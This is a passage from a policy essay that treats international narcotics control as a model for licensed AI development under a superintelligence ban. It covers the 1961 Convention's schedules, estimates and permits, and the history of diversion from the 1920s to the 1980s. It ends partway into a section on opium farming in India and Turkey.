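# Drug scheduling and licensed medical exceptions as a model for permitted AI development under a ban

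## How the 1961 Convention bans narcotics and licenses their medical use

Drug scheduling places substances on legal lists, called schedules, each with its own level of control. Internationally, it rests mainly on the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a treaty that governments adopted in 1961 and amended in 1972. Its parties generally forbid the production, sale and possession of opium, heroin, cocaine, cannabis and many other drugs, but license certain growers, factories, pharmacies, hospitals and laboratories to handle them for medicine and science. The United Nations' *Narcotic Drugs 2024*, a yearly volume of statistics, covers 136 controlled drugs. The licensed trade in them is large. In 2023 manufacturers legally made 178.8 tons of morphine, 85 tons of oxycodone (a strong prescription painkiller) and 944 kilograms of heroin, according to the 2024 report of the International Narcotics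 Control Board (INCB), which monitors the treaty.

Some proposals for a worldwide ban on superintelligence would let a supervised laboratory or a few licensed companies continue work that everyone else has to stop. The obvious worry is that permitted work will leak and undo the ban. Governments have run a similar arrangement for narcotics for more than sixty years, so there is a long record of what leaks from a licensed exception and how the controls burden the people who depend on it.

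Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though particular laws and drafts define it differently. Developers produce a modern AI model in a training run, a computation that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Nobody can measure a model's intelligence before it exists, so drafters often set AI limits in FLOP, much as drug officials set limits in kilograms.

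In drug control, the licit channel is the licensed chain of growers, manufacturers, traders, pharmacies and laboratories through which a banned drug may legally move. Diversion occurs when a controlled item passes from that channel to an unlicensed holder or use.

### The general duty and its exceptions

The 1961 Convention consolidated older law. According to a legal introduction to the treaty, the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, nine narrower agreements on narcotics came before it, six of them from 1912 to 1936. The core obligation is in Article 4 of the amended text, the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1975), which requires each party to limit every step from production to possession "exclusively to medical and scientific purposes". Article 33 prohibits possession of drugs without legal authority, and Article 36 requires parties to make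 intentional breaches punishable, with prison or some other loss of liberty for serious ones.

The same sentence therefore contains both the ban and the permission. No article outlaws morphine as such. Whether a given gram is legal depends on its purpose and paperwork. Article 1 defines some two dozen terms, including poppy straw and cannabis resin, but not the decisive phrase "medical and scientific purposes". Each government therefore decides what counts as medicine, and can change its answer. Until 2010, the United States was the only country that reported medical or scientific use of cannabis to the INCB. In 2023, 27 countries did.

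The Convention also makes several smaller exceptions alongside the main one. Industry may use a drug for other purposes if the government ensures that nobody can abuse it or recover the harmful substance from it. Manufacturers may use coca leaf to make a flavouring agent if no alkaloids, such as cocaine, remain in it. The treaty does not apply to cannabis plants grown purely for fibre and seed, and it allows ships and aircraft to carry drugs in their first-aid kits.

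Governments gave themselves a wider exemption, which lets them hold "special stocks" for special government purposes, such as a military medical reserve. They must report what they buy for these stocks but need not report the stocks themselves, and the Board has no right to question the figures.

### The four schedules

The numbering misleads at first sight, since Schedule III is the mildest and Schedule IV the strictest.

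| Schedule | What it lists | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| I | Most controlled drugs, such as morphine, fentanyl and cocaine | All the general controls: estimates, licences, prescriptions, trade permits, records and statistics |
| II | Drugs such as codeine | As for Schedule I, except that at retail states need not require prescriptions or labels with the exact drug content |
| III | Preparations with little risk of abuse, such as low-dose codeine tablets | No import or export permits; estimates cover only the drug that goes into the preparations |
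| IV | Some Schedule I drugs that the Commission regards as especially dangerous, such as heroin | All Schedule I controls, special national measures, and a possible ban on everything except research |

Schedule IV comes closest to what most people would call a ban with a research exception, but it lets each party decide whether a ban is needed. Article 2(5) requires a party to adopt whatever special measures are necessary "in its opinion". The party must also prohibit the drug if, in its opinion, conditions in the country make prohibition the best way to protect public health. The prohibition exempts amounts needed for medical and scientific research, including clinical trials, which must take place under the party's direct supervision and control.

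Both duties depend on the government's own judgement, so a government that judges differently may keep a Schedule IV drug in ordinary medicine. Doctors in a few countries, for example, prescribe heroin to people with long-term opioid dependence, which is one reason factories still legally make more than half a ton of it each year. An AI treaty with the same wording would let each government decide whether to apply its strictest tier of controls.

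### How a drug gets onto a schedule

Only a party or the World Health Organization (WHO) can start the process, by notifying the UN Secretary-General that a schedule may need changing. The Secretary-General sends the notice and the evidence to the other parties and to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states that meets in Vienna. If the notice came from a party, the WHO also receives it and makes a finding.

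The WHO assesses whether a new substance is liable to similar abuse and ill effects as the drugs already in Schedule I or II, or can be converted into one of them. Schedule IV has stricter criteria. The drug must be particularly liable to abuse and harm, and it must have no substantial therapeutic advantage that offsets this and is unavailable from other substances.

The Commission then votes on the WHO's recommendation. It can adopt or decline the recommendation but cannot choose a different schedule. The Convention sets no majority for this vote, so the Commission's ordinary rules apply and a simple majority of members present and voting is enough. The decision binds each party once it receives notice. Any party may, within 90 days, ask the Economic and Social Council, the UN organ above the Commission, to review the decision. The controls stay in force during the review, and the Council's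 decision is final. The same procedure applies to moving a drug between schedules or removing it from one, as when the Commission removed cannabis from Schedule IV in 2020.

Scheduling can be fairly fast. The Commission put the synthetic opioid butonitazene in Schedule I on 19 March 2024, and the decision took effect on 6 June, according to the INCB. In urgent cases, the Commission may order provisional Schedule I controls before it has the WHO's finding. The WHO also does not wait for proof of widespread harm. After a review in October 2025, its experts recommended Schedule I for a related opioid, N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene. According to a United Nations transcript of the presentation to the Commission, they relied on animal tests that suggested an abuse potential like that of morphine and fentanyl, on the drug's greater potency than either, and on reports of it from many countries.

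Still, the method is to list substances one at a time, and a substance that nobody has listed is outside the Convention. That gives illicit chemists a reason to keep designing new ones. (A separate treaty of 1988 covers precursors, the chemicals from which they make the drugs.)

Commission members have also become more divided. In its report for 2025, the INCB (2026) noted that members had always adopted their resolutions by consensus until 2024, when they put two to a vote. In 2025, members asked for votes on every draft. A scheduling decision needs only a majority, so the Commission can still add substances to the lists while members disagree over cannabis and how to treat people who use drugs.

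### Estimates and the ceiling on supply

A drug's schedule determines which rules apply to it. The quantity that may legally exist in a country depends on the estimate, the government's yearly statement of how much of the drug the country needs. Governments invented the estimate system between the world wars, after factories had sold large amounts of drugs to smugglers.

Article 19 requires each party to send the Board estimates of how much of each drug its people will consume for medicine and science, how much it will use to make other drugs, and how much it plans to hold in stock on 31 December. A party that grows opium poppies must also report the area and location of the fields, and one that makes synthetic drugs must report the number of factories and the amount each will produce. Each party must explain how it calculated its estimates.

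The Board examines the figures and may ask questions. It then confirms the estimate, or amends it with the government's consent. If the two cannot agree, the Board may publish its own estimate, and if a government sends nothing, the Board sets one. Countries outside the treaty get the same treatment. A government that runs short during the year can file a supplementary estimate with an explanation. The president of the INCB (2025) told the Economic and Social Council that in 2024 the Board approved or set more than 4,000 estimates covering over 1,500 tons of narcotic drugs.

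In the ordinary case, then, the government proposes its own limit and the Board checks whether it is plausible. Once confirmed, the estimate feeds into the ceiling in Article 21, which is a simple balance for each drug and each year:

manufacture + imports ≤ consumption + conversion into other drugs + exports + planned additions to stock + purchases for special government purposes

In one year, a hypothetical country's hospitals and pharmacies take 100 kg of morphine, its factories convert 40 kg into other drugs, it exports 30 kg, and it adds a planned 10 kg to its stocks. It buys nothing for special purposes. The country may manufacture and import a combined total of at most 100 + 40 + 30 + 10 = 180 kg. If it imports 60 kg, it may make up to 120 kg.

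The conversion term matters in practice because only about 18 per cent of the morphine manufactured in 2023 was used medically as morphine, according to INCB figures.

The balance counts actual quantities, up to the estimates. If a country estimates consumption at 120 kg but its patients need only 100 kg, the balance counts 100 kg, and the government cannot make and store another 20 kg unless its estimate for stocks has room. If consumption reaches 110 kg against an estimate of 100 kg, only 100 kg counts until the government files a supplementary estimate.

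If the country makes 140 kg instead of 120, the total comes to 200 kg, which is 20 kg over the limit. The country pays no fine, but any surplus left at the end of the year comes off the next year's allowance. If its needs are unchanged, it may make and import a total of 160 kg that year.

Imports are subject to a faster check. Article 31 forbids parties to knowingly allow exports to a country beyond the total of that country's estimates plus the amount it intends to re-export. If trade returns show that foreign suppliers have shipped more than this (in the example, more than 180 kg), the Board may notify the exporting states, which must then stop authorising shipments of that drug to the country for the rest of the year. They may resume if the country files a supplementary estimate, and may make exceptions for shipments they consider essential for treating the sick. This check does not cover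 what the country manufactures itself, which is counted only in the balance for the whole year.

Under Article 1, a drug counts as "consumed" once someone has supplied it for retail distribution, medical use or scientific research. International accounting for the drug ends at that point. If a pharmacist then sells morphine illegally, or a doctor prescribes it to people who resell it, the balance is the same as if every dose had gone to a patient in pain.

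### Licences, permits and returns

Each country applies the ceiling to individual firms through licences. Article 29 obliges parties to license drug manufacturers and their premises, and to issue periodical permits stating which drugs each manufacturer may make and how much. State enterprises need no licence to manufacture. Article 30 requires licences for wholesalers and distributors too, but not for doctors, pharmacists and scientists acting within an authorised profession. Patients need prescriptions. Manufacturers and traders may not stockpile more drugs than normal business requires, and everyone in the supply chain, including hospitals and laboratories, must record each acquisition and disposal and keep the records for at least two years.

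The Convention controls opium farming more closely than drug manufacturing. A government that allows opium farming must set up an agency that designates the plots, licenses each farmer for a stated area, and buys and takes possession of the whole crop within four months of the end of the harvest. Countries that had exported their own opium in the ten years before 1961 may continue to do so. Any other country must notify the Board if it wants to export up to five tons a year, and needs the approval of the Economic and Social Council to export more.

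The Convention requires two permits for trade between countries. A firm that wants to import morphine first obtains an import certificate from its own government. The exporting firm must show that certificate to its own government to get an export authorisation, which names the drug, the quantity, both firms and the period of validity, and cites the import certificate's number and date. One copy of the authorisation travels with the goods and another goes directly to the importing government. When the shipment arrives, the importing government writes the amount received on the authorisation and returns it to the exporting government. Customs officers must detain any consignment without its papers, including one in transit, and nobody may ship to a post office box.

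A smuggler with a forged certificate therefore has to deceive two governments that are in direct contact with each other. Electronic permits are even harder to forge, and the Board now runs a platform where governments can exchange them.

By 30 June each year, governments report to the Board what they produced, converted, consumed, seized and held in stock during the previous year. They report imports and exports every quarter. Each shipment should appear in both the exporter's and the importer's reports, and the Board investigates when the two disagree. In 2024 it queried discrepancies in the previous year's narcotics trade with 32 countries, 21 of which had replied by November. The Board attributed the mismatches to clerical and technical errors or to confusion over what to report, except in some cases where a country stood by its figures and the Board followed up with its trading partner.

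### The powers of the Board

The Economic and Social Council elects the INCB's 13 members for five-year terms. It chooses three from a list of medical and pharmaceutical experts drawn up by the WHO and ten from a list of government nominees. All members serve in a personal capacity and may not hold any post that would compromise their impartiality. The Board depends on United Nations funding, which has become a weakness. CND Blog's *Plenary* (2026), a set of notes by civil-society observers at the Commission's March 2026 session, records that a cash shortage kept the Board from printing its annual report on precursors.

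When a government's failures seriously endanger the aims of the treaty, Article 14 lets the Board take increasingly strong measures. The Board begins by confidentially asking for an explanation or offering consultations. It may then call on the government to take remedial measures, and may propose a study of the problem on the country's territory. If these steps fail, the Board can bring the matter before the parties, the Commission and the Council, and publish a report. Its strongest measure is to recommend that other states stop exporting drugs to the country, or importing them from it, for a fixed period or until the Board is satisfied. These decisions require nine votes, two-thirds of the Board's full membership.

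The Board has much weaker powers than an arms-control inspectorate. It has no right of entry anywhere. The government concerned carries out the proposed study itself, by whatever means it thinks appropriate, and may reject any expert the Board offers to lend. The embargo is only a recommendation, which other states are free to ignore. Article 21 is stricter, even though it is triggered by an import total rather than a serious accusation. Once the Board has notified exporters that a country has over-imported, they must stop supplying it.

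### Compliance and diversion

Membership is close to universal, with 186 parties to the amended Convention on 1 November 2024, but many governments report late or not at all. By that date 167 countries and territories, 78 per cent of those asked, had sent the INCB their estimates for 2025. During 2024 the Board had to use estimates it had set itself for 33 countries. It had received 161 returns of statistics for 2023, about three-quarters of the total, and only 99 governments had met the deadline. Reporting does not seem to have improved since. At the March 2026 session, according to CND Blog, the United States delegation complained that fewer than half of member states had filed their estimates on time and that a quarter had filed none.

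These gaps matter less than they might because most of the countries that make, trade or use large amounts do report. The Board's concern about the quality of some data, particularly from major producing and manufacturing countries, is more troubling. Estimates can also be too low. Some governments ask for far less than their patients need, and that low estimate becomes the legal limit.

In its latest report, as summarised in *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (UN Information Service, 2026), the Board says that diversion of legally produced substances is "very low". It credits the system of estimates and a similar system for psychotropic drugs, such as sedatives and stimulants, which are covered by a 1971 treaty. It says that diversion of psychotropics has "virtually stopped".

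The best support for this comes from comparing trade before and after governments required permits. The 1971 treaty does not require import and export permits for the substances in its two lower schedules, and in the 1970s and 1980s traffickers diverted them from legal international trade on a wide scale. From 1985 the Economic and Social Council asked governments to extend the permits to those substances. All the major trading countries have done so, and the INCB knows of only one case in recent years in which psychotropic substances of any kind were diverted from international trade. Other things changed over those decades, so the permits may not explain the whole decline, but the diversion occurred where permits were missing and largely stopped once governments required them.

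There are three reasons to be cautious about the broader claim. First, the Board is judging its own system. Second, it relies largely on what governments choose to tell it, and of 18 countries it asked about possible excess trade in narcotics during 2023, only six had answered by November 2024. Third, traffickers may have lost interest in legal supplies. The Board stresses that synthetic opioids are potent, easy to hide and relatively easy to make, and someone who can make fentanyl has little need to forge an import certificate for it.

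The third, and most serious, is that the evidence is strongest for international trade and the accounting stops at the pharmacy. The INCB describes the trade system as running without major challenges, but in the same report it names oxycodone as a drug commonly associated with overdose deaths from the misuse of prescription medicines, especially in North America. A legal supply system can therefore prevent nearly all diversion in international trade and still allow a great deal from the pharmacy onward.

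### Drug control in writing about AI

Few writers on AI have looked to this treaty. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman mentioned drug control in passing in 2021, in work arguing for an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most proposals for an AI treaty also draw on arms control, with good reason, because they respond to fears of a race between great powers and arms control provides for inspectors. But arms treaties deal mostly with what governments and their armed forces possess. The drug conventions deal with manufacturers, traders and researchers, most of them private, who want to keep using something useful that is dangerous in the wrong hands. A licensed exception to an AI ban would also have to govern private companies, since they do most of the world's advanced AI development.

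## Factories that sold to smugglers, and the limits that followed

Private companies were also the main problem in the 1920s. Licensed factories in western and central Europe made morphine, heroin and cocaine for hospitals and pharmacies, and some sold to smugglers too. The law did little to stop them. In a 1912 convention, governments had promised to use their "best endeavours" to confine these drugs to medical use, but no international body checked whether they did. The League of Nations took over supervising drug agreements in 1920 and first had to find out how much of the legal supply was reaching smugglers.

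According to Renborg (1964), a former official in the League's secretariat, his colleagues found from import and export returns that, on a very conservative estimate, at least 100 tons of narcotics left countries with licensed factories for unknown destinations from 1925 to 1929. In a 1927 note to Washington, which de Wit (2019) quotes in *Diplomacy and Opium*, the British government had already argued that the known leaks were presumably a small part of the whole traffic, and that controls in some countries were too weak to prevent them.

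### The Naarden factory

A chemical factory at Naarden in the Netherlands became the best-known case. It bought morphine, heroin and cocaine, largely from Switzerland, and exported them through Vienna. In January 1929, Sir Malcolm Delevingne, the British member of the League's Opium Advisory Committee, told a meeting that the owners had illicitly imported nearly two tons of heroin in 1927, along with about three-quarters of a ton of morphine and other drugs, and had sent them all over the world (Australian and N.Z. Press Association, *Drugs from Holland*, 1929). The heroin alone would have met Britain's needs for 12 years.

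The Dutch government gave the committee a report on the factory. The committee's president called it the most important document on the illicit traffic that the committee had ever received. By then the government had curbed the factory's business. But the drugs had come from manufacturers in one country, passed through an established firm in a second and left through a third, and nobody had been comparing the amount Swiss firms sent to the Netherlands with the amount Dutch patients could use.

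Other firms sold even more. In January 1930 Thomas Russell Pasha, the British head of Egypt's narcotics bureau, told the committee that he had traced drugs from a carpet seller in Cairo back to firms in Zurich, Basel and Mulhouse, in eastern France. According to a newspaper report, *Illegal Drug Trade*, one Mulhouse firm made and exported more than six tons of heroin between 1926 and 1929. The whole world needed one to two tons a year for medicine and science, so this firm alone exported roughly enough to meet that need.

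In 1924 the United States Congress tried to eliminate legal heroin by banning the import of opium for making it, and American companies soon stopped production. Smugglers kept supplying the drug from abroad, and the American heroin traffic peaked later in the decade. At the Geneva conference that produced the next treaty, the American delegation proposed that every country ban heroin manufacture, according to *Heroin and the International Conferences on Narcotics of 1925 and 1931*, but the conference rejected the proposal.

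### Permits without a ceiling

The Geneva Convention of 1925 replaced the vague promises of 1912 with specific duties. Manufacturers and traders needed licences and had to record what they made and sold. Each export needed permits from both the exporting and importing governments, as the 1961 treaty still requires. The Convention also created the Permanent Central Board, an ancestor of the INCB, to monitor the trade using governments' statistics. The Board could recommend that other states stop supplying a country that was accumulating too many drugs or becoming a centre of illicit traffic, even if that country had never joined the treaty.

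The Convention came into force in September 1928, and within five years the Advisory Committee reported that supplies from western Europe were rapidly drying up. But the Convention set no limit on how much a factory could make, and its permit system depended on governments to enforce it. A factory in a country without controls could ship drugs without permission. In December 1930 a newspaper report, *Big Drugs Seizure*, noted that more states had ratified this convention than any other sponsored by the League, but that the League was having the greatest difficulty getting it applied, especially in the Far East and South America.

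Some western European manufacturers, having lost much of their export business to the new permits, moved their operations to a country whose government licensed them but did not control where the drugs went. Renborg recalled that this "southern European country" surprised everyone at a London meeting of manufacturing countries, held before the next round of negotiations, by claiming a share of the world market. It reported exporting more than two tons of morphine and more than four tons of heroin in the first half of 1930, none of which appeared in any country's statistics of legal imports. Renborg did not name the country, but the description fits Turkey, where three large factories were then supplying the Egyptian market.

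The committee asked Turkey to attend and condemned its government in a public session. Turkey immediately cancelled the licences and joined the treaties. Most of the equipment from the Turkish factories then went to Bulgaria, where one new factory opened in October 1931 and made 1,500 kilograms of heroin in its first months. Smugglers carried the heroin in trunks to Hamburg, for the American market, and to Marseille, for Egypt and the Far East. After the League took up the matter, Bulgaria closed its factories too.

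Other manufacturers changed their product instead of relocating. Bayer and Ghodse (1999), two specialists in drug control, describe how some began to export benzylmorphine, a close relative of morphine from which buyers could easily recover morphine.

### A limit for every country

The Naarden disclosures had already convinced the Advisory Committee that the only way to control the traffic was to limit production. Its first plan divided world manufacture into quotas for the countries that already had factories. At Geneva in 1931, most delegates rejected the plan because it would have given those countries a virtual monopoly. Delevingne was so offended that he withdrew his help. The French delegate, Gaston Bourgois, and the Japanese delegation produced a new scheme almost overnight. It limited total manufacture to what patients needed but didn't specify which countries would supply them. Drafters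 of a licensed exception for AI would face a similar choice between naming the permitted developers and limiting the permitted work.

The 1931 Limitation Convention introduced the yearly estimates that the 1961 treaty later adopted. A new Supervisory Body wrote estimates for governments that filed none, including those that refused to take part. The convention also introduced the mandatory embargo on countries that import more than their estimates. In 1934 the League's Assembly noted that the embargo had already been used several times in the past year.

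A country could therefore no longer become a depot for smugglers just by staying outside the treaty. But the ceiling constrained countries outside the treaty mainly by limiting their imports. It could do little about a state that had its own opium and factories, and Renborg thought it significant that all three southern European countries the League exposed in these years grew opium. When the Convention took effect in 1933, TIME reported that six of the eight largest manufacturing nations had agreed to limit production, all except Japan and the Netherlands.

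Declared world heroin production fell from nearly 4,000 kilograms in 1930 to about 1,100 in 1934 and 600 in 1935. The true fall was probably larger, since one southern European country admitted exporting more heroin in half of 1930 than the whole world declared producing that year. Renborg wrote that diversion from the legal trade was soon limited to thefts, forged prescriptions and a small number of unethical doctors.

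Egyptian records help to separate the effects of the two treaties. The authorities recorded 10,000 seizures containing heroin in 1929 and almost 7,000 in 1931, but only 1,685 in 1932 and 377 in 1933. Most of the fall therefore came after Turkey closed its factories and before the 1931 Convention took effect. Egypt had also raised its penalties in the mid-1920s, but seizures kept rising for several years afterwards. In this market, at least, pressure on a few governments to shut particular factories seems to have achieved more than the worldwide ceiling. The ceiling may have done more to stop new factories from replacing them.

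### Clandestine laboratories and a government factory

Traffickers set up their own factories once licensed ones stopped selling to them. Authorities discovered 54 clandestine factories between 1929 and 1936, 33 of them in 1934 and 1935. Most were small laboratories with simple equipment, and they tended to be in or near countries with plenty of opium. Clandestine manufacture had become the first item of business in the League of Nations' *Report to the Council on the Work of the Twentieth Session* (1935). The historian Alan Block argues in *European Drug Traffic and Traffickers Between the Wars* (1989) that this was a consequence of the League's own policy, because its campaign of suppression irrevocably displaced manufacture for the illicit market.

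The largest known producer was a factory run by a government. Japanese firms had long made heroin for the Chinese market, and after the Second World War the Allies found large heroin factories in territory that Japan had held. According to the American narcotics commissioner, one factory in Seoul, run by the Japanese government, made 1,244 kilograms in 1938 and 1,327 in 1939, more each year than the entire world needed for medicine. Over the two years, 2,400 kilograms went to the state monopoly in Japanese-occupied Manchuria, although the normal requirement for all of China, including Manchuria, had been 15 kilograms a year. Estimates and permits depend on governments to enforce them, and in this case the government was supplying the heroin.

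The total supply of illicit manufactured drugs probably fell in the early 1930s, though these new sources replaced some of what had been diverted from factories. Diversion had averaged at least 20 tons of narcotics a year, which a few dozen small laboratories could hardly have matched. In the United States the heroin traffic dropped sharply between 1930 and 1932, and dealers generally adulterated what was left. Even so, the illicit supply of heroin must still have been larger than the medical one. In 1936 police and customs officers seized 867 kilograms of heroin worldwide, slightly more than the 853 kilograms that patients used legally, and seizures are only part of any traffic.

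### Methaqualone and the 1971 Convention

Forty years later, governments left the same gap in the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, which did not include compulsory estimates. According to Bayer and Ghodse, most members of the UN drugs commission feared that a huge number of ordinary medicines would overwhelm the narcotics system, and several industrialised countries wanted the new controls to cover as few substances as possible. The worry about numbers had some basis, since one country later exempted 1,724 products containing small amounts of the sedative phenobarbital from some of the rules.

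In its report for 1980, the International Narcotics Control Board (1980) compared European exports of amphetamines and methaqualone, a sedative Americans knew as Quaalude, to the opiate trade of the 1920s and early 1930s. Manufacturers were shipping large amounts of both drugs to developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. When the Board asked about these shipments, the governments of the supposed buyers replied that they had not permitted them.

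Both drugs were by then in Schedule II of the treaty, which did require import and export permits. Some exporting governments had authorised shipments without seeing a valid import certificate. In other cases traffickers had forged the certificates, and middlemen helped to arrange the deals. The Board presumed that it knew of only a small fraction of the cases. It also pointed out that nobody could compare what factories made with what patients needed without estimates.

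By 1981 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) believed that 80 to 90 per cent of the world's methaqualone was going into the illegal trade, according to the American broadcaster PBS. The agency estimated that 20 million pills were on American streets in 1980 and expected that number to double within a year. Some came through American doctors at "stress clinics" in large cities, which sold prescriptions for about $100, but the bulk powder came from a few factories abroad.

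Gene Haislip, the third-ranking official at the DEA, decided to go after those factories. Domino Theory's *Quaaludes, Fentanyl and the Battle for China's Help on Drugs* describes him flying in August 1980 to Barranquilla, a Colombian port he suspected was a hub of the trade. The DEA then turned to the manufacturers of the powder in West Germany, Austria, Hungary and China. The International Narcotics Control Board was also putting pressure on governments. In its next report (1981), it noted that one country had decided to curtail methaqualone manufacture, another to pass comprehensive legislation, and several to ban imports. Pakistan, which was receiving large amounts from western Europe, had banned the import of almost all psychotropic substances under international control.

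By 1984 Quaaludes had almost disappeared from the American market. The factories were one reason, but the United States had also ended legal production at home, and the DEA went after illegal laboratories. Some users may have moved to other drugs, since the counterfeit Quaaludes that dealers kept selling often contained different sedatives. Still, Haislip told PBS that the traffickers "never recouped", and nothing comparable had happened with heroin.

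### Assessments and import checks

For psychotropic drugs in general, the INCB asked governments for a simpler version of the estimates. Each country would work out roughly how much of a Schedule II drug it needed, and the Board would pass the figure to exporting countries. The Economic and Social Council endorsed this in 1981. The assessments were voluntary and non-binding, but officials could now check suspiciously large orders against them.

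Results differed between schedules, which allows a comparison within a single treaty. According to the International Narcotics Control Board's *Effectiveness of the International Drug Control Treaties* (1995), almost every government came to use the assessments for Schedule II, and the large-scale diversion of the 1970s and early 1980s came under control. In Schedules III and IV, where several governments had not yet adopted the voluntary permits and assessments, diversion continued "unabated". The Board's *Overconsumption of Internationally Controlled Drugs, 2000 INCB Annual Report* (2000) described a considerable reduction in diversion on practically every continent.

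The comparison is imperfect because doctors were also prescribing far fewer amphetamines by the 1990s, which left less legal stock to divert from Schedule II. But it fits the evidence from the 1920s, and the Board identified in its own review which controls had worked. In 1981 it had asked for quarterly trade figures, hoping to spot diversion early. By 1995 it had concluded that these did not help much and proposed going back to annual returns. It thought the best protection was to check each shipment before it left and to contact the other government as soon as an order looked suspicious.

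### Did closing the leak reduce the supply?

The case that these controls reduced diversion is strong, but the case that they reduced the total supply of illicit drugs is much weaker and depends on the drug. The 1995 review called the known diversion of narcotics between 1980 and 1992 negligible next to the volume of legal trade. Cocaine use rose sharply in roughly the same period. According to Bayer and Ghodse, the United States reported no cocaine abuse to the United Nations in 1970 and an estimated 12.2 million users in 1988. Almost none of that cocaine can have come from licensed factories. Amphetamines also stayed on the market, as clandestine laboratories replaced the diverted pills.

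The most important factor seems to be whether traffickers could make the drug themselves. When delegates in 1931 again discussed abolishing heroin, opponents argued that any trafficker could easily produce it from morphine. Morphine comes from a crop that farmers can grow in many countries. Methaqualone traffickers depended more on industry. In Egypt, for example, the INCB found people secretly pressing the drug into tablets in 1981, but they used bulk material made abroad. Controlling the legal factories could therefore cut off the American supply of methaqualone, whereas for heroin it mainly changed who made the drug.

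The United Nations' *Achievements and unintended consequences of the international drug control system* calls control of the legal trade by the middle of the twentieth century "a remarkable achievement", but describes illicit markets as an unintended consequence of the controls. This may overstate the controls' role, since smugglers were already doing good business with the help of licensed firms. The controls changed where the illicit supply came from and probably reduced it for a time.

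Official histories make the larger claim that a century of drug control greatly reduced the world's consumption of opiates. The International Narcotics Control Board's *2011 INCB Annual Report* (2011) puts Chinese consumption alone at the start of the twentieth century at more than 3,000 tons a year, measured as morphine. The Transnational Institute, a research group critical of current drug policy, cites the historian R.K. Newman to argue that the evidence does not support the usual picture of China as a nation addicted to opium, or a UN claim that perhaps one Chinese man in four was once an addict. The world market for opiates almost certainly did shrink between about 1900 and 1960, but wars also disrupted it, and how much the treaties contributed is debatable. Most of the opium in China was for smoking and never went through a European factory, so its decline is poor evidence that the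 limits of 1925 and 1931 worked.

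## Legal opium farming in India and Turkey

The 1931 limits applied to factories, which were few and fairly easy to find, but poppy farms are much more numerous. In both India and Turkey, a state agency licenses many small farmers to grow poppies for medicine and buys their whole crop, as the 1961 Convention requires for opium. Yet researchers think Indian farmers diverted hundreds of tons of opium a year around 2000, while Turkish farmers have diverted almost none since 1974. Much of the difference comes from how each country's farmers harvest the plant.

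### Gum and straw

The juice of a poppy pod contains morphine, codeine and thebaine, which is the raw material for oxycodone. To collect the juice as gum, known as raw opium, workers lance each pod by hand, let the juice ooze out and scrape it off. Users can take raw opium as it is, and refiners can turn about ten kilograms of it into one kilogram of heroin. A farmer with a small plot therefore ends the harvest with a few kilograms of a finished drug that has illegal buyers.

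Officials can measure the field, but they can learn little about the harvest from its size because yields vary with the weather, soil and disease. After farmers scrape off the gum, officials can see from the scars that the plant was lanced, but not how much gum came out or who has it now.

A farmer who sells straw leaves the pods uncut until harvest, then crushes them and sells the dry plant matter without the seeds. The morphine is still spread thinly through the straw. According to Windle (2016), in *Preventing the diversion of Turkish opium*, extracting it takes expensive equipment that is hard to hide, and traffickers have little interest in buying straw. Straw is also bulkier than gum. India now has some straw growers too, and according to Vikaspedia's *Annual licensing policy for cultivation of opium poppy*, they had to deliver at least 800 kilograms per hectare in 2024–25. The minimum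 for gum in India's main growing states was 54 kilograms per hectare in 2006.

A straw farmer could still lance some pods secretly before the harvest, but an inspector walking past the field can see the scars. Any scar in a straw field is evidence of an offence, whereas every pod in a gum field has scars. Eurasianet's *Turkey Postcard* points out that missing pods are noticeable too.

An AI model's weights are more like opium gum than poppy straw, since they are compact and complete. They are slightly less convenient for a thief, who would need specialised chips to run a large model.

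### India's minimum yield

India is the only country that exports opium gum legally. According to its Department of Revenue, the government names the areas where farmers may grow poppies each year and publishes the conditions for a licence. The most important condition is a minimum yield, and a farmer who delivers less per hectare can't get a licence for the following year.

Paoli, Greenfield and colleagues, in *The global diversion of pharmaceutical drugs* (2009), described how India's system worked in practice. They interviewed officials, drug users and dealers at eight sites and reviewed about 180 court cases. Between 1996 and 2006, the Central Bureau of Narcotics licensed 72,000 to 160,000 farmers a year, each with at most a fifth of a hectare. About 800 officials measured the plots before sowing and patrolled them until shortly before the harvest. From 2003, the Bureau also checked the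 planted area against satellite images. During the harvest, it relied on village headmen to record how much opium gum each farmer collected every day. The Bureau then bought the gum and took it to its processing centres.

The minimum yield limits how much a farmer can hold back without losing the licence:

amount a farmer can hold back = area × (actual yield − minimum yield)

In 2006 the average licensed plot was a tenth of a hectare. To qualify for the next licence, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh or Rajasthan with a plot of this size had to deliver 5.4 kilograms of opium, at a rate of 54 kilograms per hectare. The average yield that year was 61.2 kilograms per hectare, or 6.12 kilograms from such a plot. A farmer with an average crop could have kept 0.72 kilograms, about 12 per cent of the harvest, and still qualified. A more skilled farmer with a yield of, say, 75 kilograms per hectare could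 have kept 2.1 kilograms, or 28 per cent.

The government paid about $32 a kilogram in 2006, so the compulsory 5.4 kilograms earned around $173. Traffickers had paid between $107 and $320 a kilogram a few years earlier. At those prices, selling them the extra 0.72 kilograms would have brought a poor household $77 to $230, possibly more than the whole legal delivery. The state paid a premium for gum above the minimum, but far too little to compete with traffickers.

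The example probably understates the problem. The average of 61.2 kilograms per hectare is the 427 tons the government bought divided by the 6,976 hectares farmers reported harvesting. It leaves out any gum they had already sold to someone else, so true yields may have been higher.

A higher minimum would leave less to steal, but it would also take licences away from honest farmers with poor soil or a bad season. Growers have fought to keep it low, with some success. In the early 1990s the government tried to raise it from 34 kilograms to 38, but settled for 37 after growers and 14 members of parliament objected. In late 1997 about 30,000 growers gave up their licences to demand a lower minimum and more land. The Bureau issued 26,000 new licences in three days, but officially farmers harvested only a third of the licensed area in 1998. The next year the government cut the minimum to 30 kilograms.

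Farmers could also avoid the minimum by reporting that the crop had failed. The headman had to inspect the field and make sure the farmer burned what was left. Officials blamed the losses on drought, disease, insects and the nilgai, a large antelope said to eat poppies. Several people told Paoli and colleagues that headmen signed false declarations for a fee. Many headmen had ties of caste, kinship or debt to the growers they were supposed to watch, particularly the large landowners. To keep the headmen loyal, the government raised their commission from 1.5 to 10 per cent of the price of the opium.

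### How much Indian farmers divert

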